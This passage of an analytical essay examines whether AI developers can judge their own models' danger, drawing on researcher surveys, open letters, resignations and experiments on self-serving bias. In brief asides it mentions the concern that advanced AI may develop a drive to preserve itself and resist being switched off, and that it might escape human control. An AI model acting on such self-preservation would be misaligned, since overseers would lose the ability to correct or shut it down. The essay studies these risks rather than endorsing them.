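These stories can't show that builders who recognise a danger usually act on it in the end, though they may leave readers with that impression. We hear about researchers who change course because they give interviews and write essays, but not about those who have the same doubts and keep working without leaving a record.

Suppose 200 researchers have seriously considered that their work might be catastrophic, and ten of them change course. Eight of those ten become known for it. Of the 190 who carry on, only four become known as people who saw the danger, perhaps because they founded a company or because somebody happened to ask them. A historian who finds these twelve cases reports that two thirds of those who see the danger change course, when the true figure is 5%. The estimate is wrong because the historian doesn't know how many researchers saw the danger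 and carried on.

Some evidence suggests that the quiet group was large. Slate Star Codex quotes Russell as saying that senior people who had never expressed any concern in public privately thought the field had to take the issue very seriously. He gave no names or numbers, and he had been trying to win these people over, so he may have mistaken politeness for agreement. If he was right, many researchers who saw a danger were missing from the public record in 2015.

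The list is a better starting point than the conversion stories because its author chose people for what they had said about AI, not for what they did next. It has ten names besides Turing and Good. Only Omohundro is listed as having made beneficial AI his main occupation. Legg was at DeepMind, Russell was advising safety organisations while remaining a professor, and most of the others are listed as working researchers or authors. Some of them thought the change would be good, so they had no reason to stop. The list includes only eminent people who had spoken out more than once, so it too leaves out everyone who kept quiet.

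The record also leaves out other people. Some researchers examined the argument, found a flaw and never wrote it down, so the record probably understates the number of thoughtful sceptics like Goertzel. Some left the field without explaining why. And some students who might have become excellent AI researchers took the danger seriously at twenty and chose another subject. Including any one of these groups would not make builders look uniformly better or worse, so nobody can correct the record by guessing.

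How much researchers stand to lose by speaking out probably also affects who gets remembered. Hinton left his job at an age when most people have retired, ten years after he and two colleagues had sold their company to Google for $44 million. Bengio was a famous professor with a secure post. A thirty-year-old engineer with a mortgage and unvested shares would give up more by speaking out and get less attention from journalists. Perhaps people with less to lose are more likely to change their minds, or perhaps they are only more likely to be heard when they do. The seven cases in the table, all famous people, fit both explanations and are far too few to show which is right.

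### Whether the late converts are the ones who are wrong

Hinton and Bengio may have been roughly right for forty years and gone wrong in 2023, rather than finally seeing the truth that year.

This has some merit. Both had just discovered that they were badly wrong about the speed of progress, and people embarrassed by one error often overcorrect into the opposite one. It is easy to credit a fluent machine with more understanding than it has, and Hinton's example was a joke that ChatGPT explained only after he had given it a hint. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't qualify anyone to predict how governments or superintelligent machines will behave. A warning can also benefit the person who gives it. An inventor who says that his invention could end the world is also saying that it is one of the most important inventions ever made, and people listened to Hinton far more widely after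 he left Google than before.

Bengio writes that cognitive biases are most likely still affecting his own thinking, and he asks people on both sides of the debate, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty. He considers confident predictions of doom no more reasonable than dismissing the danger as science fiction.

But Hinton doesn't fit the description of a late convert well, since his doubts about control were on record eight years before he left. The evidence that changed the two men's minds was mostly public, as anyone could test ChatGPT and compare GPT-4 with it. Other experts didn't always change their minds when results surprised them. In October 2014, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research lasting at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a system that captioned photographs.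 Poggio told Khatchadourian that the system was only making automatic associations. He added that if human intelligence was the same thing, he had been wrong, and asked, "How do you decide?"

His question is a good one, because people can nearly always redescribe an achievement to fit their old forecast. Bengio did this for a month or two, looking for ChatGPT's mistakes, and then stopped. This doesn't prove that his new estimate is accurate, but it does show that some evidence could change his mind, which is hard to establish about someone whose opinion has never moved. LeCun's consistency alone doesn't show whether he has better judgement or is better at resisting evidence.

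The sceptical reading also gives less support for trusting builders than it appears to. If Hinton's alarm in 2023 was a mistake, then one of the most accomplished builders of AI badly misjudged its danger after fifty years of working on it. If the alarm was justified, he was wrong in 2015 to rule out human-level AI before 2070, and he kept working on AI in the meantime. Either way, long experience of building the technology didn't prevent him from making a large error about it.

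Comparing the three prize-winners raises the same difficulty. They had the same training and knew each other's work, yet in 2023 two of them thought that AI might threaten humanity's survival, while the third, LeCun, thought that controlling it would be relatively easy. LeCun worked for a company that was investing heavily in AI, and Hinton had just left one, so their interests differed as well as their opinions. But Hinton was still working for Google when he told Bostrom that he felt hopeless, and nothing suggests that LeCun would have agreed with him if he had left his own job. Experts on neural networks can evidently hold either view, so an outsider has to look at the arguments and at which forecasts have already come true.

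## What AI researchers say in surveys, open letters and resignations

Surveys give a better idea of how many researchers think AI is dangerous and keep building it than the careers of seven famous people do. They also include researchers no journalist has interviewed. AI Impacts, the research project that interviewed Rohin Shah in 2019, runs the longest series of these surveys. Four times since 2016, it has asked people who publish in leading AI venues when they expect AI to match humans and how good or bad they think the outcome will be.

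### What half the field thinks possible

AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026 but surveyed the researchers in December 2024. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

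AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the average 18.3%. Others got one of two close variants, such as the same question limited to the next hundred years. Across all three versions, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

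*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median answer to the general question was 5% and the average was 16.2%. So the median doubled in about a year, while the average rose by two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a small part of the sample changes its mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, depending on the question, had already given at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

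Some AI researchers saw a risk of extremely bad outcomes from AI before ChatGPT was released. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers to divide their probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for the worst outcome. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) also reports 5%, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports only 2% on a similar question in a separate survey from 2019.

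Many respondents are both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to something like extinction.

But AI Impacts asked about AI as a whole, so half of AI researchers don't necessarily think that their own work endangers humanity. A researcher who answers 10% may work on software that finds tumours in scans, and she can reasonably think that the danger comes from other laboratories.

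Worried researchers don't all want to slow down, either. AI Impacts asked respondents what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the latest round, 34% chose slower than the current pace, 29% the current pace and 34% faster. If the people who answered this question were typical of the whole sample, at least 17% of researchers, or a third of the worried ones, gave a 10% chance of catastrophe without choosing a slower pace. Some may expect AI to save more lives than it risks, or think that slowing down wouldn't make it safer.

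### The nine in ten who didn't answer

Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) summarizes the results of the 2023 survey. In a comment on it, a reader called lilly objected that researchers who aren't concerned about the risks may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently.

Only a strong bias in who responded could completely explain away the result. If only 25% of all researchers would give a 10% chance of catastrophe, compared with the 51% of respondents who did, worried researchers must have been about three times as likely to answer as their colleagues.

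In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace, who leads the surveys, gives several reasons to doubt that this happened in 2023. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so the questions about extinction didn't drive many away. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. This last result is good evidence that activists didn't produce the 5% figure, but it doesn't rule out a milder bias. The risk of bias is also greater in the latest round, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

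Strong selection of respondents can outweigh every other influence on a survey's results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question with a median between 40% and 60%. People who publish in AI are also a selected group, perhaps in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent those who are optimistic about the field's potential.

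The respondents may also have no settled view to report. In the latest round, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same odds for the automation of every occupation only by 2098. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates ought to be fairly close, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. If the wording changes their forecast that much, the respondents probably haven't worked out the chance of extinction to within a few percentage points either.

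Only 3% of the more than 4,000 AI researchers in another survey named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question, Portfolio reports. The results don't contradict each other, because someone can think extinction is possible and still worry more about fake news. But you might expect a person who really believed in a 10% chance of everybody dying to mention it first. Perhaps many respondents accept the probability when asked about it but otherwise don't think about it, as Bengio says he did for years.

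Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes the more basic objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction against a record of past extinctions. AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are rough, but points out that people used to reassure the public by saying that nobody who worked in AI was worried. The surveys are enough to refute that claim, even if the forecasts in them are wrong.

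### Whether the unworried haven't read the arguments

AI Impacts' figures don't explain why some researchers worry and others don't. Field (2025) tried to find out in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers. About 10% answered, and the final sample had 111 experts, two thirds of them academics.

The surveyed researchers fell into two rough groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Despite this split, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

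Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will have reason to seek the same things, such as staying switched on. Steve Omohundro's chess machine illustrates this idea. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Among people who knew "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

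Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. That may be true, but the survey can't show it, because people who start to worry about AI then read about it, so the concern may have come first. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship programme on AI risk. Presumably they applied because they were already worried, and learned the vocabulary there. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology than people who can't, but that doesn't mean sceptics of astrology need to study it more.

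The link is also weak. The correlation between familiarity with "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation. Familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

Field's survey included an experiment that tested this more directly. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that avoided the subject. The passages barely changed respondents' opinions. This is slight evidence against the idea that exposure to the arguments creates concern, but only 87 people completed enough of the survey to be useful, or about 22 for each passage, and five minutes of reading is little exposure.

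### The people who build the largest models

The surveys provide the weakest evidence about researchers at frontier developers, whose judgement matters most here. AI Impacts finds its sample through published papers, and these companies publish less and less. In 2023 it found that the median risk estimate was at least 5% among both industry and academic researchers, but most of the AI industry doesn't train frontier models.

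Field asked industry, academic and safety researchers whether catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. The gap between people who build AI and people who study its dangers is large, but it seems to come from very few respondents. Every average for the safety group is a multiple of one-seventh, and every industry average is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests that seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry answered these questions. With groups that small, two or three different volunteers could have changed the gap substantially.

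*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know something the academics don't, or people who expect explosive growth may be keener to work where they think it will start.

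None of these studies properly compares the employees who make models more capable with the colleagues who check whether those models are safe. That would require an anonymous survey of randomly selected employees at several frontier developers, with questions about their own projects as well as AI in general.

### Two letters

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff anonymously contact the board, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish people who go public when other routes have failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

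"Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026 with more than 1,100 signatories from nearly a dozen companies. They included Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. The signatories wrote that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with emerging risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight. They also warned that competitive pressure makes it hard for a company to slow down alone.

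In a little over two years, a warning that some employees would make only anonymously became one that their bosses signed. That is progress in disclosure, but signing required little of the signatories. They asked for the option to slow down later, which committed nobody to slowing down now, and they could keep their jobs and go on training models. The request also fits the race argument, since a developer that wants to stop only if its rivals do can sign in good faith.

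A list of signatures also doesn't show how many employees read the letter and declined to sign, or why. They may have seen little danger, thought the letter too weak, or feared for their careers. If the chief executive has signed, employees may even find it more awkward to refuse than to sign.

### Those who left and those who stayed

Resigning is a bigger sacrifice. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the thirteen, had left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him criticising the company. He thought refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI withdrew the threat after press reports, but he couldn't have known it would when he refused.

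Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned the following month, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His resignation was, as reported, a protest against reckless development, but within weeks he was working on safety at Anthropic, another frontier developer.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, made a similar move in 2026, from OpenAI to Anthropic, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He had spent three years working on capability rather than safety, in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic that September, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested.

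Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately" (quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*). If he is right, these people see a danger and don't fully disclose it. He thought many people at OpenAI kept building AI because they hadn't deeply absorbed the risks, while those at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first (reported in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*).

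This is one man's impression of his colleagues after less than a year at Anthropic. He also claimed that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but "could" might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance, and those call for very different behaviour.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon but stayed in his job. He put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger called the risk from present models low.

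Coxon and Hubinger broadly agree about the danger, so the difference between their jobs might explain why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Coxon made models more capable, while Hubinger tries to make them safe. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who had signed the 2024 letter under his own name, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that figure absurdly high. He says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduces the risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* takes his remarks from interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, held with twelve current and former laboratory employees.

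Nanda's reason is good if it is true, but he has to judge for himself whether it is, and his salary depends on the answer. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told the interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, safety staff were over-represented, and those with something to say were the most willing to talk.

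Capability researchers can't use Nanda's reason so easily, and very few of them have explained themselves in public. Nor is every alarmed employee in the safety teams' range of 10% or so. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

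Other departures are harder to interpret, because people usually leave a job for several reasons and the one they announce may not be the deciding one. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 and later said that Coxon was right and that it was "literally my day job to think about how to stop" the danger. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left the same company after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies. Common Dreams reports both cases in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The Greek news site Reporter.gr reports that a safety researcher left Anthropic earlier in 2026 to pursue poetry, warning that the world was in peril.

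Each such resignation also lowers the share of worried researchers at the company. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 researchers put the risk of catastrophe above 25%, and ten of those 20 resign. The share who are this worried falls from 20% to 11%, even though the company's models are no safer. A survey of the remaining staff would look more reassuring than one from the year before, and the discussion at the next release meeting would sound more reassuring too.

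## Experiments and measurements of how people judge when they have a stake

Resignations change who judges a company's model, and a stake in the outcome may also change how those people read the evidence. In a 1954 study, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that each team's supporters counted fewer fouls against it than its opponents did. Presumably few of the students were cheating, and the counts differed because the two groups saw the game differently.

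### How a sincere person reaches a convenient verdict

Unlike a liar, someone whose reasoning is motivated believes the convenient answer and would repeat it in private. Fines for false statements and protections for whistleblowers can deter or expose lies, but they do little about a false belief that everyone in the company shares.

The bias can enter when people decide what to look for. In an experiment by Saul Kassin and colleagues, which the economist David Autor describes in his lecture notes (Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*), people played detectives and questioned suspects about a mock theft. The researchers told some detectives beforehand that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that only 20% were. They instructed all of them to judge accurately as well as to get a confession, but the detectives' expectations substantially affected their conclusions.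 Other people then listened to recordings of the interviews. They judged 40% of the suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt and 30% when the detective had expected innocence, though a gap that size could be due to chance.

These detectives expected a particular answer and had no financial stake in it, but hoping for an answer can bias a search in much the same way as expecting one. A team that hopes its model is harmless may spend its time on tests it expects the model to pass. An outsider who sees only the results then has to judge the model by the tests the team chose.

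Uneven standards of proof, such as rerunning a test only after a worrying result, can do more damage than people expect. Suppose a test flags a dangerous model 70% of the time, and an engineer reruns it up to twice after a flag, accepting the first clean result. If the runs are independent, the model passes 66% of the time instead of 30%, because it fails only if all three runs flag it (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%). Rerunning the test can help if the engineer does it regardless of the first result. If the engineer always ran the test three times and went with the majority, the model would pass only 22% of the time.

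People can also change what counts as a good result. In an experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis, which Babcock and colleagues describe, participants had to say how much somebody who had worked ten hours should get if somebody who had worked seven hours got $25. They said $35.24 on average when they had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 when the other person had. Equal hourly pay would be $35.71, and equal total pay would be $25. Both principles are respectable, and participants leaned further towards equal hourly pay when it favoured them.

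Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, asked teachers' unions and school boards in real pay negotiations in Pennsylvania which other districts they considered comparable, and found that both sides had a self-serving sense of fairness. Autor cautions that this wasn't an experiment and that the negotiators may have chosen their answers strategically. An AI company makes a similar choice of comparison when it decides whether to judge its model by absolute or marginal risk.

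### One accident, two sides

The best-known experiments on this bias use the same lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. In one of them, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), one participant played the motorcyclist and another the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and knew that the other side and a judge had read them too. Before bargaining, each wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus.

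Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle. The driver started with $10, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money. Each side paid 50 cents in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. According to Autor, two people who never settled paid $2.50 each in fees, which left the motorcyclist with 56 cents and the driver with $4.44. If they had settled on the judge's figure at once, the motorcyclist would have had $3.06 and the driver $6.94.

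Across these experiments, people playing the motorcyclist predicted an award almost twice as large as people playing the driver did. The bonus was only a dollar, but it gave them some reason to report what they really thought, so lying is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

The 1995 experiment varied when people learned their roles. Some pairs learned them before reading the case, and others learned them just before bargaining, after they had read the case and made both estimates. About 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

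People who did the reading before they were given a role made unbiased estimates, as expected. Once they had their roles, they had as much money at stake as everybody else and as much reason to bluff, yet they nearly always settled. If greed or stubbornness at the bargaining table had caused the failures to settle, it would not have mattered when people learned their roles. The bias seems to arise during the reading, while people are deciding which facts are important. According to Autor, the design rests on the hypothesis that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

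Earlier studies couldn't establish that biased ideas of fairness cause strikes. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that negotiators with more biased ideas of fairness went through longer strikes in a bargaining game, but quarrelsome people might both hold extreme opinions and bargain badly. Changing only when people learn their roles avoids this problem, because quarrelsome people should be equally common in both groups.

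An AI researcher assessing a new model is like the participants who knew their roles first, because she may have worked for the company for years before she reads the test results.

### Whether the money matters

The bias may arise without a desire to win. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned 391 students at two leading American law schools to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as a judge in a mock Supreme Court hearing of a real insider-trading case. Afterwards, he asked them in an anonymous survey which side would win. Half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with 40% of the judges and 20% of the defendant's lawyers.

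Most of the students had been assigned their side less than an hour earlier, and they gained nothing by predicting either outcome. The hearing was over, so they no longer had a client to please. Spamann therefore prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning". People who argue for a side may fit the facts into a story that supports it, and keep believing that story after they stop arguing.

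Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to help much. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants investigated a university cheating case on behalf of either the university or the student. They favoured the side they had worked for, despite instructions to be fair and objective. Spamann reminded some of his students that they were now neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it, but his sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the reminder.

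If merely arguing for a side is enough to bias someone's judgment, an AI researcher could give away her shares and still be biased. Yudkowsky's early career fits this, since he held on to a dangerous plan for years on a modest salary. Such a bias would also mean that a company can't make its safety team neutral just by paying a fixed wage, if the same people help prepare the case for release.

### Smaller effects in later studies

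Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the lawsuit experiment in a computer laboratory. As in 1995, pairs who knew their roles before reading the case settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner then combined the old and new results in a Bayesian analysis, which measures how far the data should shift belief between rival hypotheses. It assigned most of the credibility to the hypothesis that there is no effect. They still call the replication a success, because the result went in the same direction and biased weighing of the legal arguments completely accounted for it.

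That is a generous reading. The replication gives some support to the explanation but makes the famous difference in settlement rates look like an overestimate. Spamann's larger gap doesn't contradict this, because his students stood up and argued for their side, and he measured their predictions rather than whether they could settle.

The evidence is weaker for another kind of self-serving belief. In 2015 Rafael Di Tella and colleagues reported that people who were able to take more of another person's money came to believe that the other person was more corrupt, which made taking it easier to justify. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a similar experiment with a larger sample and didn't find this. If anything, people who could take more believed the other person was less corrupt. So a stake doesn't bias every judgement, and these experiments can't support the claim that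 a particular group must be biased because it stands to gain.

### "I have examined my reasoning, and I'm not biased"

People are bad at noticing this bias in themselves. Babcock and her colleagues warned participants about it in an earlier version of the lawsuit experiment, but the warning changed neither the estimates nor the settlements. Participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

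In 2002, the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross gave the name "bias blind spot" to people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others. They described several biases to participants, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and asked them how prone they and the average American were to each. Participants generally rated themselves as less prone. In a follow-up, participants who had rated themselves better than average on various qualities read about people's tendency to do this. Most insisted that their ratings had been accurate, or even too modest.

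Pronin and Matthew Kugler's later explanation was that we judge other people's bias by what they do, but our own by looking inward for a biased thought. Motivated reasoning usually leaves no such thought. The engineer who reran the alarming test accurately remembers having a sensible worry about false alarms.

A researcher's assurance that she is objective is therefore honest but is very weak evidence of objectivity. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of unbiased researchers would give it, and so would 90% of biased ones. An outsider who began 50% confident that she was unbiased should then be about 51% confident after hearing it. The change is small whenever the two rates are close. Admitting to possible bias isn't much better evidence, since people can say they might be biased and then change nothing. An outsider learns more from how the researcher chose the tests, and from whether she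 wrote down in advance what result would have stopped the release.

The blind spot affects critics too. Someone who has warned about AI for ten years also has a role, a reputation and a side in the debate, and will find it easier to notice the builders' bias than their own.

### Being wrong without wanting to be

People can be badly overconfident even when they have nothing to gain: they give too high a probability to what they expect, or too narrow a range for an unknown quantity. Self-interest tends to push an estimate in a convenient direction, while overconfidence makes its margin of error too small, whichever way the estimate is wrong.

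In a study published in 1976, the engineers Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known experts in soil mechanics to predict how high an embankment could go before the clay under it failed. Each expert also gave a 50% interval, a range meant to have an even chance of containing the true height. Builders then added earth until the embankment collapsed, and the true height was outside all seven ranges.

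If seven well-calibrated experts each give a range with a 50% chance of containing the true value, an average of 3.5 ranges will contain it. If their errors are independent, between two and five ranges will contain it 87.5% of the time, and all seven will miss it only once in 128 attempts. But the experts were predicting the same collapse from much the same information about the soil, so their errors were probably related. If all seven had given the same range, they would all have missed half the time. The result from one embankment is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than seven independent misses would be.

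In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared historical measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, with later, much more accurate values. They found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge put the speed of light at 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The value accepted today is about 299,792, so he was off by roughly four times his stated error.

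Physicists had no financial reason to prefer a slower speed of light, so money can't explain the pattern. They may have had a smaller stake in reporting impressive precision. They may also have contributed to the pattern by searching hard for mistakes when a result disagreed with the accepted value and stopping when it agreed. The main difficulty, though, is that scientists can calculate the random scatter in repeated measurements but have to guess at the errors nobody has thought of.

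Overconfidence matters most when people estimate the chance of a rare disaster. Suppose an engineer estimates the height at which an embankment will fail and stops building three standard deviations below it. If her errors follow the usual bell curve, the chance of collapse is about 1 in 740. If her errors are actually twice as large as she thinks, she has stopped only one and a half standard deviations below, and the chance is about 1 in 15, roughly fifty times higher. The ranges she considers 50% likely to contain the true value would still contain it 26% of the time, so she could be right often enough not to suspect how badly she had misjudged the risk of collapse.

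This is a problem for self-assessments of AI even if the builders have no conflict of interest. A team might estimate a model's abilities without any favourable bias but understate its own uncertainty, and so be far too confident that a safeguard will hold.

### What might make builders better judges than law students

Expertise helps people understand a case, but it doesn't reliably remove the bias. Working lawyers are also too optimistic about the outcomes of their own cases, though Spamann notes that lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so some may have taken a case because they already believed in it. In another study he discusses, law students were still biased after spending a median of more than 30 hours on a moot court competition. Intelligence doesn't clearly help either. Richard West and colleagues found in 2012 that people who scored higher on cognitive ability tests had,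 if anything, slightly larger blind spots.

Feedback can help a lot if it is quick and hard to explain away, as it is for weather forecasters. People in legal disputes don't get that kind of feedback. Babcock and colleagues point out that these people would have to go to trial repeatedly and keep getting disappointing awards, and even then they might blame unfair judges. AI developers get fast feedback on whether a model can write working code, but a team whose model behaves badly in a safety test can blame the test.

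People often confuse two effects of high stakes. A builder who might die in a catastrophe has a strong reason to get the answer right, while one who owns shares has a strong reason to want a particular answer. Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested the first effect by offering students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to problems people often get wrong. The students took longer, but their answers improved little or not at all. The problems tested errors such as ignoring how common something is, not self-serving bias, so the study shows only that caring about getting the answer right doesn't automatically produce a good one.

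Listing the weaknesses of their own case reduced participants' bias in the lawsuit experiment. Babcock and colleagues asked some of their business students to do this before bargaining. The gap between the two sides' predictions fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% (9 of 26) to 4% (1 of 23), though the sample was small. The instructions also told participants whether judges usually award more or less than people on their side expect, so some may simply have adjusted their guesses in that direction. But warnings about the bias hadn't worked before, which makes it more likely that writing the list helped.

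AI companies could use this exercise, and the colleagues who criticise Anthropic's draft risk reports already do something like it. Nobody has shown that it still works when the weaknesses people list might delay a product worth billions of dollars, or when those people know what the chief executive would like them to list.

The laboratory results don't measure how large the bias is inside an AI company. Law students are given a side at random and drop it the same afternoon, while AI researchers choose theirs and may keep it for a career. On the other hand, researchers have colleagues who check their work, weeks to think, and a reputation to lose if a model does harm. Studies of industry-funded drug trials and experiments on auditors come closer to their situation. Spamann found a gap of 30 percentage points among law students, but subtracting 30 points from a developer's confidence would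 be arbitrary. His result doesn't even show that most people are biased, since the same gap could arise if 70% of the students were unaffected and the rest simply predicted a win for their own side.

The experiments are a better guide to where to expect bias than to how much to expect. The lawsuit gave both sides plenty of good arguments, so people could choose among them. An engineer has little such freedom when counting that a model solved 80 problems out of 100, but a great deal when judging whether those problems were hard enough or how likely the model is to escape human control. A developer's published test scores therefore deserve more trust than the conclusions it draws from them.

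## How scientists and engineers judged their own hazards in other fields

Physicists, biologists, engineers and drug companies have judged hazards they created when lives depended on the answer, and in most of these cases we know what happened next. Historians write more about the disasters, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often builders misjudge hazards. They are better evidence of how those mistakes happen and of what helped when builders got it right.

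### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They feared that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei fuse and release enough energy to fuse their neighbours, until all the air had burned. They were judging their own project in wartime, and many thought Germany might get the bomb first, but they would also have died with everyone else if the atmosphere had ignited.

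Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation in a secret report, LA-602. A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Most of the loss is radiation from hot electrons, which air is too transparent to trap. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists assumed that practically every collision caused a reaction. Wherever else they were unsure, they also chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The narrowest margin was about 1.6 to 1, at a temperature far higher than any bomb then planned could produce in a large enough volume of air.

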